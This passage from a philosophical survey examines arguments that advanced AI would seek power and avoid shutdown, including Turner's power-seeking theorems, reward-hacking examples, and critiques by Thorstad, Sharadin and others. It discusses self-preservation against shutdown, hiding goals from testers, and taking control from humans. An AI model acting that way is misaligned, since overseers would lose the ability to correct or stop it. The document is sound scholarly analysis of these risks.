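The possibility reading is enough to answer someone who thinks intelligence guarantees good goals, and Armstrong's arguments make a good case for it. Showing that misaligned AI is likely requires knowledge of the systems people will build. Arbital's draft notes on the thesis describe a claim closer to what is needed, which is that the development methods available to humans can produce both AI that shares our values and AI that doesn't. A defender would have to establish this for the methods developers actually use, and then say how often those methods go wrong.

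Dung offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, where researchers can train systems to score highly on a very wide range of reward functions, including ones that make little sense. Some systems have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing as the designers intended. A system's ability to score well is thus largely independent of what the reward function rewards. Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could be used to train the broad abilities of a superintelligence, and whether the point extends to systems that acquire their abilities in other ways. He also infers a system's final goal from its reward function, but the two can differ, as they did for the agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests.

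Dung says that to refute Bostrom's thesis, a critic must show that having or learning certain problem-solving abilities requires particular final goals. It would also matter which goals those were, given Christiano's worry that human values might be among the ones that powerful AI cannot have. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, describes an intermediate case in which an AI's goals might settle at any of a limited number of end points as it reflects. Developers would then have to find out which end points are good and start the system close enough to a good one.

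A critic who rejects only the independence reading has less to prove. They would need to show that, in the systems developers build, greater capability tends to come with better goals, perhaps because the same companies are working on both. This would not refute Bostrom's thesis, but it would make the thesis a much weaker reason for alarm. The critic would also need evidence that the pattern continues once systems become capable enough to hide their goals from the people testing them.

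## Whether a useful means gives an agent a reason to pursue it

Thorstad would not rob a bank, though he has plenty of uses for money. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the stolen money is worth 10 to him and that he counts the harm to other people and to the rule of law as a loss of 50. The robbery then has a net value of −40, so he doesn't commit it. If an honest job would bring him 8 and harm nobody, he takes the job. So he pursues money, but only in ways that his other goals allow. He admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, but he doesn't abandon them for a large gain.

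The example shows that what serves one of an agent's goals may not serve the agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival, that staying in operation may serve one of an agent's goals but not its final goals taken together. This is easy to miss because Bostrom's definition refers to "the agent's goal" in the singular. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that convergence scenarios tend to involve an agent with one overriding goal that determines everything else it wants, whereas agents with many goals have to compromise between them.

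However, an agent can have several goals and still have no reason against seeking power. An AI that valued only paperclips, staples and drawing pins would have no goal that counted against seizing a steelworks. Thorstad does not rob the bank because some of his goals concern the people he would harm. Whether AI systems will have goals like that, and give them enough weight, is a question about alignment. Defenders therefore often argue that AI systems will be misaligned before arguing that they will seek power.

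### How severe the misalignment would have to be

Thorstad calls this the argument from misalignment. Its first premise is that people will soon build and deploy many kinds of misaligned AI agents. Its second is that misaligned agents would probably pursue certain things, such as power, so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Together, the premises are supposed to imply Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would go that far.

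The two premises are both easy to accept only if "misaligned" means something different in each. If a system is misaligned whenever it has a goal that is undesirable from a human point of view, the first premise is probably true. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but nobody would expect it to take over the world. The second premise is plausible only for much worse cases, and Thorstad describes two. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent gives some kinds of human disempowerment far less negative weight than it should. In rapid swamping, an agent values something else so strongly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity.

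Suppose a well-designed agent would count human disempowerment as a loss of a million units of value. An agent that counted it as a loss of only 10 would be underweighting it, and would accept it to get 11 paperclips worth 1 each. A second agent might count the full million but value each paperclip at 1, however many it made. It would also disempower humanity if that let it make two million paperclips.

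Defenders usually give two reasons to expect bad goals. The first is reward misspecification, in which developers reward a system for something that only roughly matches what they want. One agent, rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Researchers who wanted a system to stack a red block on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block over. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a far worse case, in which a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials.

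Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that works well in training but badly elsewhere. The agent that collected keys and ignored chests is one example. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then chopped so fast in new environments that it destroyed the forest. Defenders add that developers may not notice such faults, because advanced systems are hard to interpret and might have reasons to hide their goals.

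Thorstad accepts that all this can happen to some degree, but denies that anyone has given good reason to expect it to become severe enough for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Russell's scenario is a natural worry if developers have to write a goal into a system as a crude formula, but language models understand what people mean much better than such a formula could express it. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he notes was far from the best model available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused, saying its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. He makes a similar point about misgeneralisation. A simple agent trained on one game may come to value keys, but a system trained on text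 from nearly every area of human knowledge has met a much broader range of situations, which he expects to narrow its errors. He says no known example comes close to the severity required.

A defender can reply that the conversation with GPT-4o tests knowledge more than motivation. It shows that the model could work out what people would object to. Dung's distinction between moral knowledge and moral motives suggests that a system could know this and still act on other goals. Thorstad says that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it, so both a safe system and a dangerous one might have refused. The model also had no opportunity to infect anyone.

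The defender's second reply is rapid swamping, in which a small error in how much a system values something can have large effects if the value adds up without limit. If the system values each cup of green tea slightly too much, the excess over trillions of cups could outweigh almost anything. The risk depends on whether the system's values have ceilings, and the size of the error in a single case is a poor guide to that.

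These replies weaken Thorstad's grounds for reassurance, but they don't establish severe misalignment. His examples still show that one can't extrapolate directly from tomatoes and blocks to systems trained on human text. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* also accepts that current models' behavior doesn't fit the classic arguments, but it doesn't conclude that the models are safe. To argue that these systems are dangerous, one would have to explain how training on human text could produce an agent that cares too little about human control.

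### The exchange over *AI Survival Stories*

A dispute in the journal *Philosophy of AI* concerns the same gap. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, examines a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" also covers a drastic and lasting fall in population, or people losing control of their own future. A survival story is a way one of the premises could be false. In the alignment story, AI systems become extremely powerful but do not destroy humanity, because doing so would not serve their goals. *AI Survival Stories* uses instrumental convergence as one of several challenges to this story. According to the paper, power is a means to whatever other goals a system has, and seizing control of the Earth would help the system achieve them.

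In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies that the convergence thesis is too weak for this purpose. Even if some AI systems seek power, we cannot infer from the thesis how much they will seek or how they will trade it off against other things they value. A father needs some power to care for his children, but it does not follow that more power is always in his interest. Cappelen and his co-authors had also suggested that more capable agents tend to use more resources. Svarc answers that more capable agents often have more complicated goals, which might include deferring to people, avoiding violence or respecting procedures.

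He says that his opponents need a much stronger claim, which he calls Instrumental Power Risk: for a wide range of goals that a future AI system might plausibly have, its best chance, all things considered, of achieving what it cares about is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. He argues that *AI Survival Stories* does not defend this claim. It resembles Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but is about what would be best for the system by its own standards rather than what systems would probably do.

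Svarc also compares AI systems to nation-states, which pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others, and come into conflict. Before concluding that a very powerful state with these traits would destroy humanity, we would also want to know about its weapons and the people in charge of them.

In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they are sympathetic to the general point. They accept that AI systems may not want power strongly enough to seek human extinction, and they cite work by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow and by Tarsney as evidence that researchers are still investigating how strong convergence arguments are. But they note they never claimed alignment was very unlikely to succeed, only that there is a real chance of failure over thousands of years. They also think the comparison with states is too reassuring. States deter one another because each can do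 the others serious damage, and humanity might be unable to deter a system vastly more powerful than itself.

Cappelen and colleagues then offer a way to strengthen the argument by assuming more about the circumstances AI systems will face. People might constantly destroy these systems and replace them with better ones, take the products of their work, and frustrate most of their goals. In such conditions, a desire for power or survival would be more likely to end in catastrophe. The estimate now multiplies three probabilities: that an AI system seeks power and survival, that people treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe follows if both happen. With made-up values of 80%, 25% and 20%, the result is 4%. Cappelen and colleagues say that for their purposes the argument need only lower the probability of successful alignment by a few percentage points.

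This is a reasonable answer to Svarc, whose standard is demanding for people who claim only that failure is a serious possibility. But it changes what convergence contributes, because the usefulness of power is no longer enough to conclude that nearly any goals would lead to catastrophe. That conclusion also depends on how people treat AI systems, which people could change, and on a third probability, which already depends on how such a system would weigh power against everything else it values.

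### Sharadin's reconstruction of Bostrom

Thorstad and Svarc grant that power would be useful and ask whether other goals would outweigh it. A more basic objection comes from Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, who doubts that acquiring vast resources furthers most goals at all. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows:

1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to go after extreme amounts of physical resources if, and only if, doing so promotes one of its goals.
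2. Going after extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal that such an agent might have.
3. So nearly every such agent, whatever it wants, has an instrumental reason to go after extreme amounts of resources.

The first premise applies a general view about instrumental reasons. If I want to stay dry and my umbrella works, I have a reason to open it in the rain. If the umbrella is full of holes, or if I want to get wet, I have no such reason. Sharadin accepts this view, and the argument is valid, so whether it is sound depends on the second premise.

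Some philosophers deny that wanting something is enough to give a person a reason to pursue the means to it. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz says that a murderer cannot create a reason to poison his victim just by making it his goal to kill him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a madman who wants to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a button will do it. We may deny that he ought to press the button, yet his intention to press it would be coherent with his aim. That coherence matters for predicting what he will do, so denying that an AI has a reason to pursue a useful means offers little comfort about whether it will.

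Older philosophical arguments also conclude that nearly all agents share certain reasons, but they use those reasons to support morality or justice. On a common reading, Immanuel Kant argued that people with limited powers will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so they have a reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls argued that any rational person would want certain "primary goods", and used this to defend principles of justice. Christine Korsgaard argues that rational agents have reason to value their own capacity to have goals, and tries to derive a commitment to morality from this. A defender of Bostrom can say that these conclusions depend on facts about human beings. Kant's argument, for instance, relies on people needing each other, and a superintelligence might not need anyone.

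Sharadin thinks we shouldn't rely on intuition to judge the second premise, even though it looks obvious at first. Energy, for example, helps with almost any project, and an agent can sell what it doesn't use. His reason for caution is that if the conclusion is true, perhaps nobody should build such systems, or perhaps "it's time to build a bunker". He wants an exact account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and he finds two kinds of account in the literature.

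### Promotion as raising a probability

On the probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely than it would be under some baseline. Bostrom seems to have this in mind when he writes about increasing the chances that a goal will be realised. The difficulty is choosing the baseline.

Suppose an action promotes a goal only if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would. Artie has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it unless they do something, such as sending a follow-up email. Artie can then promote the goal by doing nothing, but doing nothing doesn't meet this condition, because it can't make success more likely than it already does.

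We might instead compare what happens if the agent acts with what would happen if they didn't. Suppose Artie will get the job if they write to either the department chair or the dean, and will write to the dean if they don't write to the chair. Artie would get the job either way, so this baseline implies that writing to the chair does not promote getting it.

A third option is to compare the probability of success just after the action with the probability just before it. Artie now wants tenure. They have an 88% chance of publishing regularly, which gives a 95% chance of tenure; a 10% chance of publishing sporadically, which gives 75%; and a 2% chance of publishing nothing, which gives 0.1%. Before Artie decides, the probability of tenure is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 91%. If Artie decides to publish sporadically, it falls to 75%. This baseline implies that sporadic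 publication sets Artie back, even though it gives them a far better chance of tenure than publishing nothing.

Sharadin's solution, developed with Finnur Dellsén, is to drop the single baseline and say that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. If this is right, instrumental reasons are comparative too, and Bostrom's second premise is incomplete until someone specifies the alternative.

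Whether an agent has an instrumental reason to do something depends heavily on the alternative. For almost any goal a man called Brett might have, he is more likely to achieve it by eating people than by eating poison. So he has an instrumental reason to eat people rather than poison. But this is no reason to fear him unless he is likely to face that choice.

The same holds for resources. Pursuing extreme amounts rather than none promotes almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if a system has to choose between those two options. Sharadin suggests that we could prevent such choices by giving every agent, including artificial ones, a basic income. It would be dangerous if nearly every agent had reason to pursue extreme rather than moderate amounts, but for many goals doing so brings no benefit. A person who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed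 with one dollar as with a million. Someone whose goal is to belong to the middle class would do worse with extreme wealth.

Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating the decimals of pi, for which more resources always seem to help. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most superintelligent agents would have such goals. He also distinguishes having more resources from pursuing them. He would happily have many millions of dollars, for example, but would rather not pursue them. Extreme amounts are harder to acquire than moderate ones, and failure may be more devastating, so the attempt could make an agent less likely to achieve even an open-ended goal.

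### Promotion as improving the fit

The second account defines promotion in terms of fit rather than probability. A goal represents the world as being a certain way, and an action promotes the goal if it makes the world fit that representation better. If Sia wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, each grain she counts improves the fit. One attraction of this account is that an agent can promote a goal it can't possibly achieve. Nobody can achieve the goal of achieving nothing, because success would be an achievement, but someone with that goal can still move closer to it by spoiling their other plans.

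Sharadin argues that extra resources don't improve the fit unless the goal itself involves extreme resources. A millionaire who gains a dollar is no closer to having bought gum, and owning more of the beach does not mean that Sia has counted more of it. The reply that resources make Sia more likely to finish counting returns to the probabilistic account, which needs an alternative action for comparison.

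This part of Sharadin's case is less convincing. If a world includes its whole future, the world in which Sia first acquires a million counting machines may also be one in which she eventually counts more sand, so it fits her goal better. If only the immediate results matter, the account excludes many ordinary means. For example, buying an umbrella on a dry day promotes staying dry, even though it doesn't make anyone drier at the time. Sharadin notes that supporters of the account usually combine it with a probabilistic one, because they accept that raising the probability of achieving a goal also promotes it.

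A defender can also answer the gum example. On the probabilistic account, any increase in the chance of getting gum counts, however small. The shop might have run out, and a buyer with a million dollars could send people to every other shop in town. Bostrom's machine keeps checking whether it has made exactly 32 paperclips for the same reason. Sharadin can reply that acquiring a million dollars takes time and brings risks. He also argues in a companion paper that dangerous instrumental reasons, if they exist, are probably very weak. But a weak reason can still decide what an agent does if the agent has no reason against it. Whether it has one depends on its other goals, as in the bank robbery.

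The claim that agents have a reason to pursue survival may be easier to defend than the same claim about resources. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if a goal requires a system to keep operating for some time, shutting it down earlier means it achieves less of the goal, whether or not the general convergence thesis is true. This seems right for an agent that can achieve its goal only by staying in operation. But the gum buyer needs to survive only until it has the gum, and such a modest goal gives it no reason to resist being switched off afterwards.

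Sharadin's objection is strongest against the words "almost whatever". Bostrom wanted to reach a frightening conclusion while assuming almost nothing about a superintelligence's goals, but whether pursuing extreme resources is better than pursuing moderate ones depends heavily on those goals. A defender of Bostrom could give up this generality and argue that developers will build systems with open-ended goals, since companies rarely want a fixed amount of profit. Sharadin accepts that a superintelligence with such a goal would be dangerous if the goal did make extreme resources worth pursuing.

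### The timing problem

Tarsney explains that predictions based on instrumental convergence assume only that an agent is minimally rational about means. Omohundro and Bostrom predict that such an agent will keep its final goals intact. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality about means does not require this. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to apply even to agents that never question their ends.

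Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal before the second day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first. She does the first day's painting but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants to paint the wall, and she leaves it unfinished.

It is hard to identify a time when Marian was irrational. On the first day she had the goal and did the painting it required. She did not paint on the second day, but by then she had no goal that required it. Southan and his co-authors conclude that giving up a goal is not in itself a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

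The obvious reply is that Marian went wrong on the first day, when she decided not to press the button even though she still wanted a blue wall and knew that she would not get one. Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They accept that it would normally be irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal, as Marian would by throwing away the second day's paint. But they make an exception where the missing means is the goal itself, because by the time the wall remains unpainted, painting it is no longer Marian's goal.

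One critic in the LessWrong thread on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that this misidentifies what makes someone irrational. On the critic's view, a person is irrational if she doesn't take a necessary means to her goal, whether or not she ends up achieving it. Someone who throws away paint she needs is irrational when she throws it away, even if a neighbour later brings her more. Keeping the goal is as necessary to Marian's project as keeping the paint, so she was irrational when she chose not to press the button.

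The critic has the stronger argument if Marian's goal is that the wall should be blue. Other participants in the thread used utility functions to discuss whether all goals are like that. For example, a system will make 10 paperclips today whatever it does. Tomorrow it will make 10 more if it keeps its present goal, or 10 cakes if it switches goals today. If it judges the whole future by today's goal, keeping the goal scores 20 and switching scores 10, so it keeps the goal. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, both options score 20, so it has no reason to prefer either.

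Most writers on AI risk have the first kind of system in mind. One participant adds that the second kind would be strange, because it would want to give itself extremely easy goals. Southan replies that his argument does not depend on agents seeking satisfaction in this way. He claims only that giving up a goal leaves no goal unsatisfied. Another participant suspects that Southan's idea of a goal leaves out the desire to achieve it, which is what makes a goal affect behaviour.

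Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he does not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. He claims only that they could do so without being irrational about means. A participant responds that developers may well build systems that protect their values the way Gandhi would protect his opposition to murder. The participant argues that people are roughly like this, that current AI systems seem to be a little like it, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are not. Southan finds this plausible but points out that it relies on assumptions about the systems people will build, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would also hold for a completely alien mind.

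If the argument about Marian works, it may apply to survival as well. A chess robot that lets someone switch it off has no goals afterwards, so when it fails to play, it isn't failing at a goal it has at that time. This gives anyone who accepts the conclusion about Marian some reason to doubt that means-rationality requires a chess robot to avoid being switched off. But people who think that a robot that wants to play chess plainly has a reason to stay on should be suspicious of the conclusion about Marian.

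## Theorems on keeping options open and avoiding shutdown

Sharadin argued that whether an agent has reason to pursue extreme resources depends on its goals and its alternatives. It might still be possible to prove that power is the better choice for most goals, with a precise definition of "most". Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, showing that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown.

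### States, rewards and power

Their model is a Markov decision process, a standard way of representing choices over time in reinforcement learning. The world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. In Pac-Man, for instance, a state is everything on the screen, and the actions are the directions the player can move. The agent receives a reward R(s) whenever the world is in state s, and the reward function R represents the agent's goal.

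A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards matter. A reward n steps away counts for γ^n times its full value. A reward of 8 three steps away is therefore worth 1 now if γ is 0.5, and about 7.8 if γ is 0.99. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns a higher discounted total reward. V*_R(s, γ) is the discounted total reward an optimal policy earns from state s.

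Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging how well an optimal agent could do from a given state across many reward functions:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions, weighted by a probability distribution D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into something like an average per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

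Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent permanently stuck in one state gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in will choose the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4, and with twelve it is 12/13.

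These figures depend on the distribution over reward functions. If the only possible reward function gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, then shutdown gives the agent as much power as it could have. Turner and colleagues therefore look for results that don't depend on choosing one distribution. They consider all the permutations of a reward function, which are the reward functions produced by shuffling its rewards among the states. "x is at least as great as y for most reward functions", written x ≥most y, means that for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations make x greater than y as make y greater than x. They treat probability distributions over reward functions in the same way.

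### The two theorems

Each policy leads to a pattern of visits to states, with later visits discounted. Let F(s) be the set of patterns available from state s. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if we can swap the labels of some pairs of states so that every pattern in F(s′) becomes a pattern in F(s). For example, the only pattern available from shutdown is to stay there. If the agent can also stay in another state s, swapping the labels of s and shutdown turns "stay in shutdown" into "stay in s", so F(s) contains a copy of F(shutdown).

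With some technical details left out, the theorems are:

1. Having more options tends to mean having more power. Whenever a copy of F(s′) can be found inside F(s), POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ.
2. Keeping options open tends to be optimal. Let a and a′ be two actions available in s. Suppose the patterns available after a contain a copy of those available after a′, and the agent can reach the states that follow only by taking one of these actions now. Then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ) for every γ, where P is the probability that the action is optimal.

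Both proofs rely on swapping labels. If a reward function makes a′ strictly better than a, swapping the rewards according to the copy produces one that makes a strictly better than a′. Different reward functions produce different swapped functions, so the permutations that favour a′ cannot outnumber those that favour a.

Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, but Turner and colleagues have a more widely applicable result for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Such an agent cares only about where it ends up, not what happens on the way. If it can end up in shutdown or in at least two other lasting states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while other moves can lead to thousands of lasting patterns. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions,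 even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

The theorems don't imply that optimal agents always seek power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east to one with power 2/3, but with random rewards, north-east is optimal two times in three. This can happen if the northern state is one of three places where the agent could stay for good, and north-east is the shorter way to the other two. Going north would keep all three available but usually be a detour.

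### An example with four lasting states

Suppose an agent can move from its starting point to shutdown, a factory, a library or a garden, and will then stay there permanently. Each state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. The discount rate is very close to 1, so the reward at the starting point hardly matters. The four lasting states are equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best in one case in four.

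Counting permutations gives the same answer. We can assign the rewards 9, 3, 2 and 1 to the four states in 24 ways. Six of these put the 9 on shutdown, and the other 18 put it somewhere else.

The agent avoids shutdown three times in four, but it avoids the garden equally often. The mathematics doesn't make shutdown less attractive than any other single place where the agent could remain forever. The agent usually avoids shutdown because it is only one of many options, so the result depends on how many alternatives we count and whether we should treat them equally.

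### Whether avoiding shutdown leads to taking over

Thorstad has three objections to using these theorems in the argument from power-seeking. One, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems support the wrong claim. The argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the theorems most naturally support the claim that an agent already trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off. That is a useful reply to someone who thinks we could simply unplug a dangerous system, but it assumes that the system is dangerous.

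Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They don't prove this, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others. Thorstad also points out that power in their sense is compatible with good intentions. For example, an agent that wants to save the whales would want to be in the best position to do so.

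Thorstad, following Gallow, objects to the argument that an agent would disempower humans to keep its options open. Disempowering them could also remove options, he says, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. But the theorems don't require an agent to keep every option. A defender could treat "take control" and "leave humans in charge" as the two actions in the second theorem. If the futures available after taking control contain a copy of those available otherwise, most reward functions favour taking control at least weakly, even if some futures are lost.

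This is probably the strongest answer to premise shifting, because it applies the theorem directly to the outcome people fear. It assumes that the attempt would succeed, that control would open up more futures, and that the number of futures is a good guide to what an agent will want.

An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals more directly with taking resources from humans. As Thorstad (2024) describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the universe consists of regions, the agent can move resources between them, and its utility is the sum of its utilities for each region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region and could do better elsewhere with the resources it would gain from that region, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region or uses them up. The same holds if the agent cares about the region, as long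 as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

In their illustration, each region contains bits. Destroying an ordered bit releases a unit of energy, which the agent can use to restore a spent bit in another region. If the agent values each ordered bit at 1 in the human region and at 3 elsewhere, it gains 3 − 1 = 2 from each exchange, so it will destroy bits in the human region as long as it can use the energy elsewhere. If its designers had set the human region's value at 5, it would move resources towards humans instead. Thorstad therefore finds the results unsurprising. They show how badly things could go for a region that an agent values too little, but they give no reason to expect it to value the human region too little.

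### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad's second objection, threat durability, is that developers might easily remove the threat. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that an agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the second theorem implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal.

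In the example with four lasting states, suppose we add a door that leads to twelve more lasting states, all harmless. There are now sixteen, and if their rewards are independent, going through the door is best with probability 12/16. The probability that shutdown is best falls from 1/4 to 1/16. If the twelve states replace shutdown, as in Thorstad's version, going through the door is best with probability 12/15.

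Thorstad thinks this presents Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If most agents would go through the door, developers could make them harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But perhaps a sophisticated agent would notice that counting one kind of sheep is much like counting another, and would value all twelve states alike. In that case, we can't infer much from the number of states behind the door. If the twelve states always share the same reward, for example, the door counts as one option alongside the original four, and it is best only one time in five. We also can't infer much from shutdown being only one state, since replacing it with a large network of states would barely change what the agent does.

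A defender should accept that the agent would see through Dreamland, and reply that futures in the outside world differ in ways that matter to the goals developers want. A system that designs cars has to care about differences between cars, and Dreamland has no cars. A company would have little use for a system that preferred Dreamland to its work, so the systems it deploys will tend to have goals that concern the outside world, and both Dreamland and shutdown are poor options for such goals.

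I see no problem with this reply as a claim about commercial systems, but it changes the argument. The tendency is now derived from an assumption about which goals developers will choose, as well as from the structure of the environment. Anyone who makes that assumption has to consider whether developers will also choose goals that include deference to people.

The way we describe the world also affects the count. In the model, an agent that has been shut down still formally takes actions, though they have no effect. Suppose each state also includes a log of every action so far. The world works exactly as before, but shutdown now leads to as many different states as anything else, because each sequence of actions produces a different log. If the rewards of all these states are independent, shutdown no longer leaves the agent with less power. Ruling out such rewards because it would be very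 odd to care about a log requires another judgement about which goals are realistic.

### Goals that an agent might have had

Thorstad's third objection, motivational inertness, is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, even though many permutations of those values would make it do something else.

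The permutations would matter if the agent could easily have had one of those other sets of values. A defender might say that the agent ended up wanting shutdown by luck, and that if we train many such agents, we should expect most to avoid it. Thorstad replies with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding the options of blackmailing and murdering her greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but hardly increases the chance that he would have become a criminal.

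He thinks something similar holds for an AI system that can learn values and has been trained reasonably well. It could learn morality far from perfectly and still conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They say that counting permutations equally is a choice, that some may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They intend their theorems to indicate what to expect of an arbitrary reward function when we have no other information. The best defence of the theorems is that designers must then supply that information. If only a small share of reward functions lead an agent to accept shutdown when it should, designers have to find one of them, which may be hard.

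This defence shows that designers can't rely on chance, but not that they will fail. Thorstad's upbringing also had to pick out a small share of the possible values, and it apparently succeeded. His comparison is weaker than it looks, however, because we have long experience of how people with human parents and human brains usually turn out, and much less of what training does to an AI system's values.

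### From optimal agents to trained ones

The original theorems cover agents that act optimally and see the whole state of the world, and real systems do neither. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision-making process is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward function used in training, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If there are more ways to redirect it towards the larger of the two sets than back again, most settings lead it there.

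Suppose a clumsy agent looks at two of the four lasting states, chosen at random, and goes to the better one. If shutdown has the highest reward, the agent ends up there half the time, because it looks at shutdown only half the time. If shutdown has the second-highest, third-highest or lowest reward, the probabilities are 1/3, 1/6 and 0. Across all the ways of assigning the rewards, the agent chooses shutdown one time in four on average, as an optimal agent does. By contrast, an agent that always took the leftmost path would not be retargetable, because changing the rewards would not change its behaviour.

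This is an improvement because it answers the complaint that no actual system is optimal, and developers want retargetable methods to train systems for many different tasks. But the result still concerns most settings of the process, where "most" again means most permutations. Developers don't choose settings by shuffling them, so Thorstad's third objection still applies.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar went further in 2023 by accounting for the effects of training. They assume that a system learns one of the goals compatible with the rewards it received in training. These goals match in the situations that came up in training but can differ elsewhere. The system then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the learned goal is like a random pick from the compatible ones, Krakovna and Kramar prove that the system is likely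 to avoid shutdown.

This comes closer to answering the third objection, because it leaves out goals that training would have eliminated. Thorstad's preference for helping old ladies would survive such a process if his upbringing had covered similar cases. The remaining difficulty is how training affects the goals it doesn't eliminate. In the example of the four lasting states, suppose, with made-up numbers, that training has fixed the value of shutdown at 0.6 and left the other three values open. If those are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is best with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. If training has fixed the value of shutdown at 0.95, the probability is about 86%. Neither figure is right if what the system learned in training also influences the three open values.

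Neither extension deals with premise shifting. Thorstad notes that both sets of results concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that more argument is needed to reach a conclusion about the disempowerment of humanity.

Turner now takes a much more limited view of his theorems. He has written that it is a misconception to treat the reward function used in training as the trained system's goal. He thinks rewards gradually strengthen some of the system's ways of computing what to do, without necessarily making it want reward. He has also conceded to a critic that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. The critic had observed that a human who was optimal for reproduction would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help anyone predict what people do. Turner still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems about utility functions that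 a system might have internally, but applying them to trained systems requires a separate argument that those systems have such utility functions.

His wider view of AI risk has changed too. In an interview with Doom Debates, a show about the dangers of AI, he recalled that in late 2021 he put the chance of doom at 80 to 85% if people developed human-level AI. He began to reconsider in early 2022 after meeting Quintin Pope, a researcher at his university, and he now says that technical work on alignment has gone very well.

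### Whether training is like a random draw

The same issue arises in a broader dispute about counting arguments. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives their general form: we are drawing from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, so we will probably get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In the AI version, the Xs are goals incompatible with human survival.

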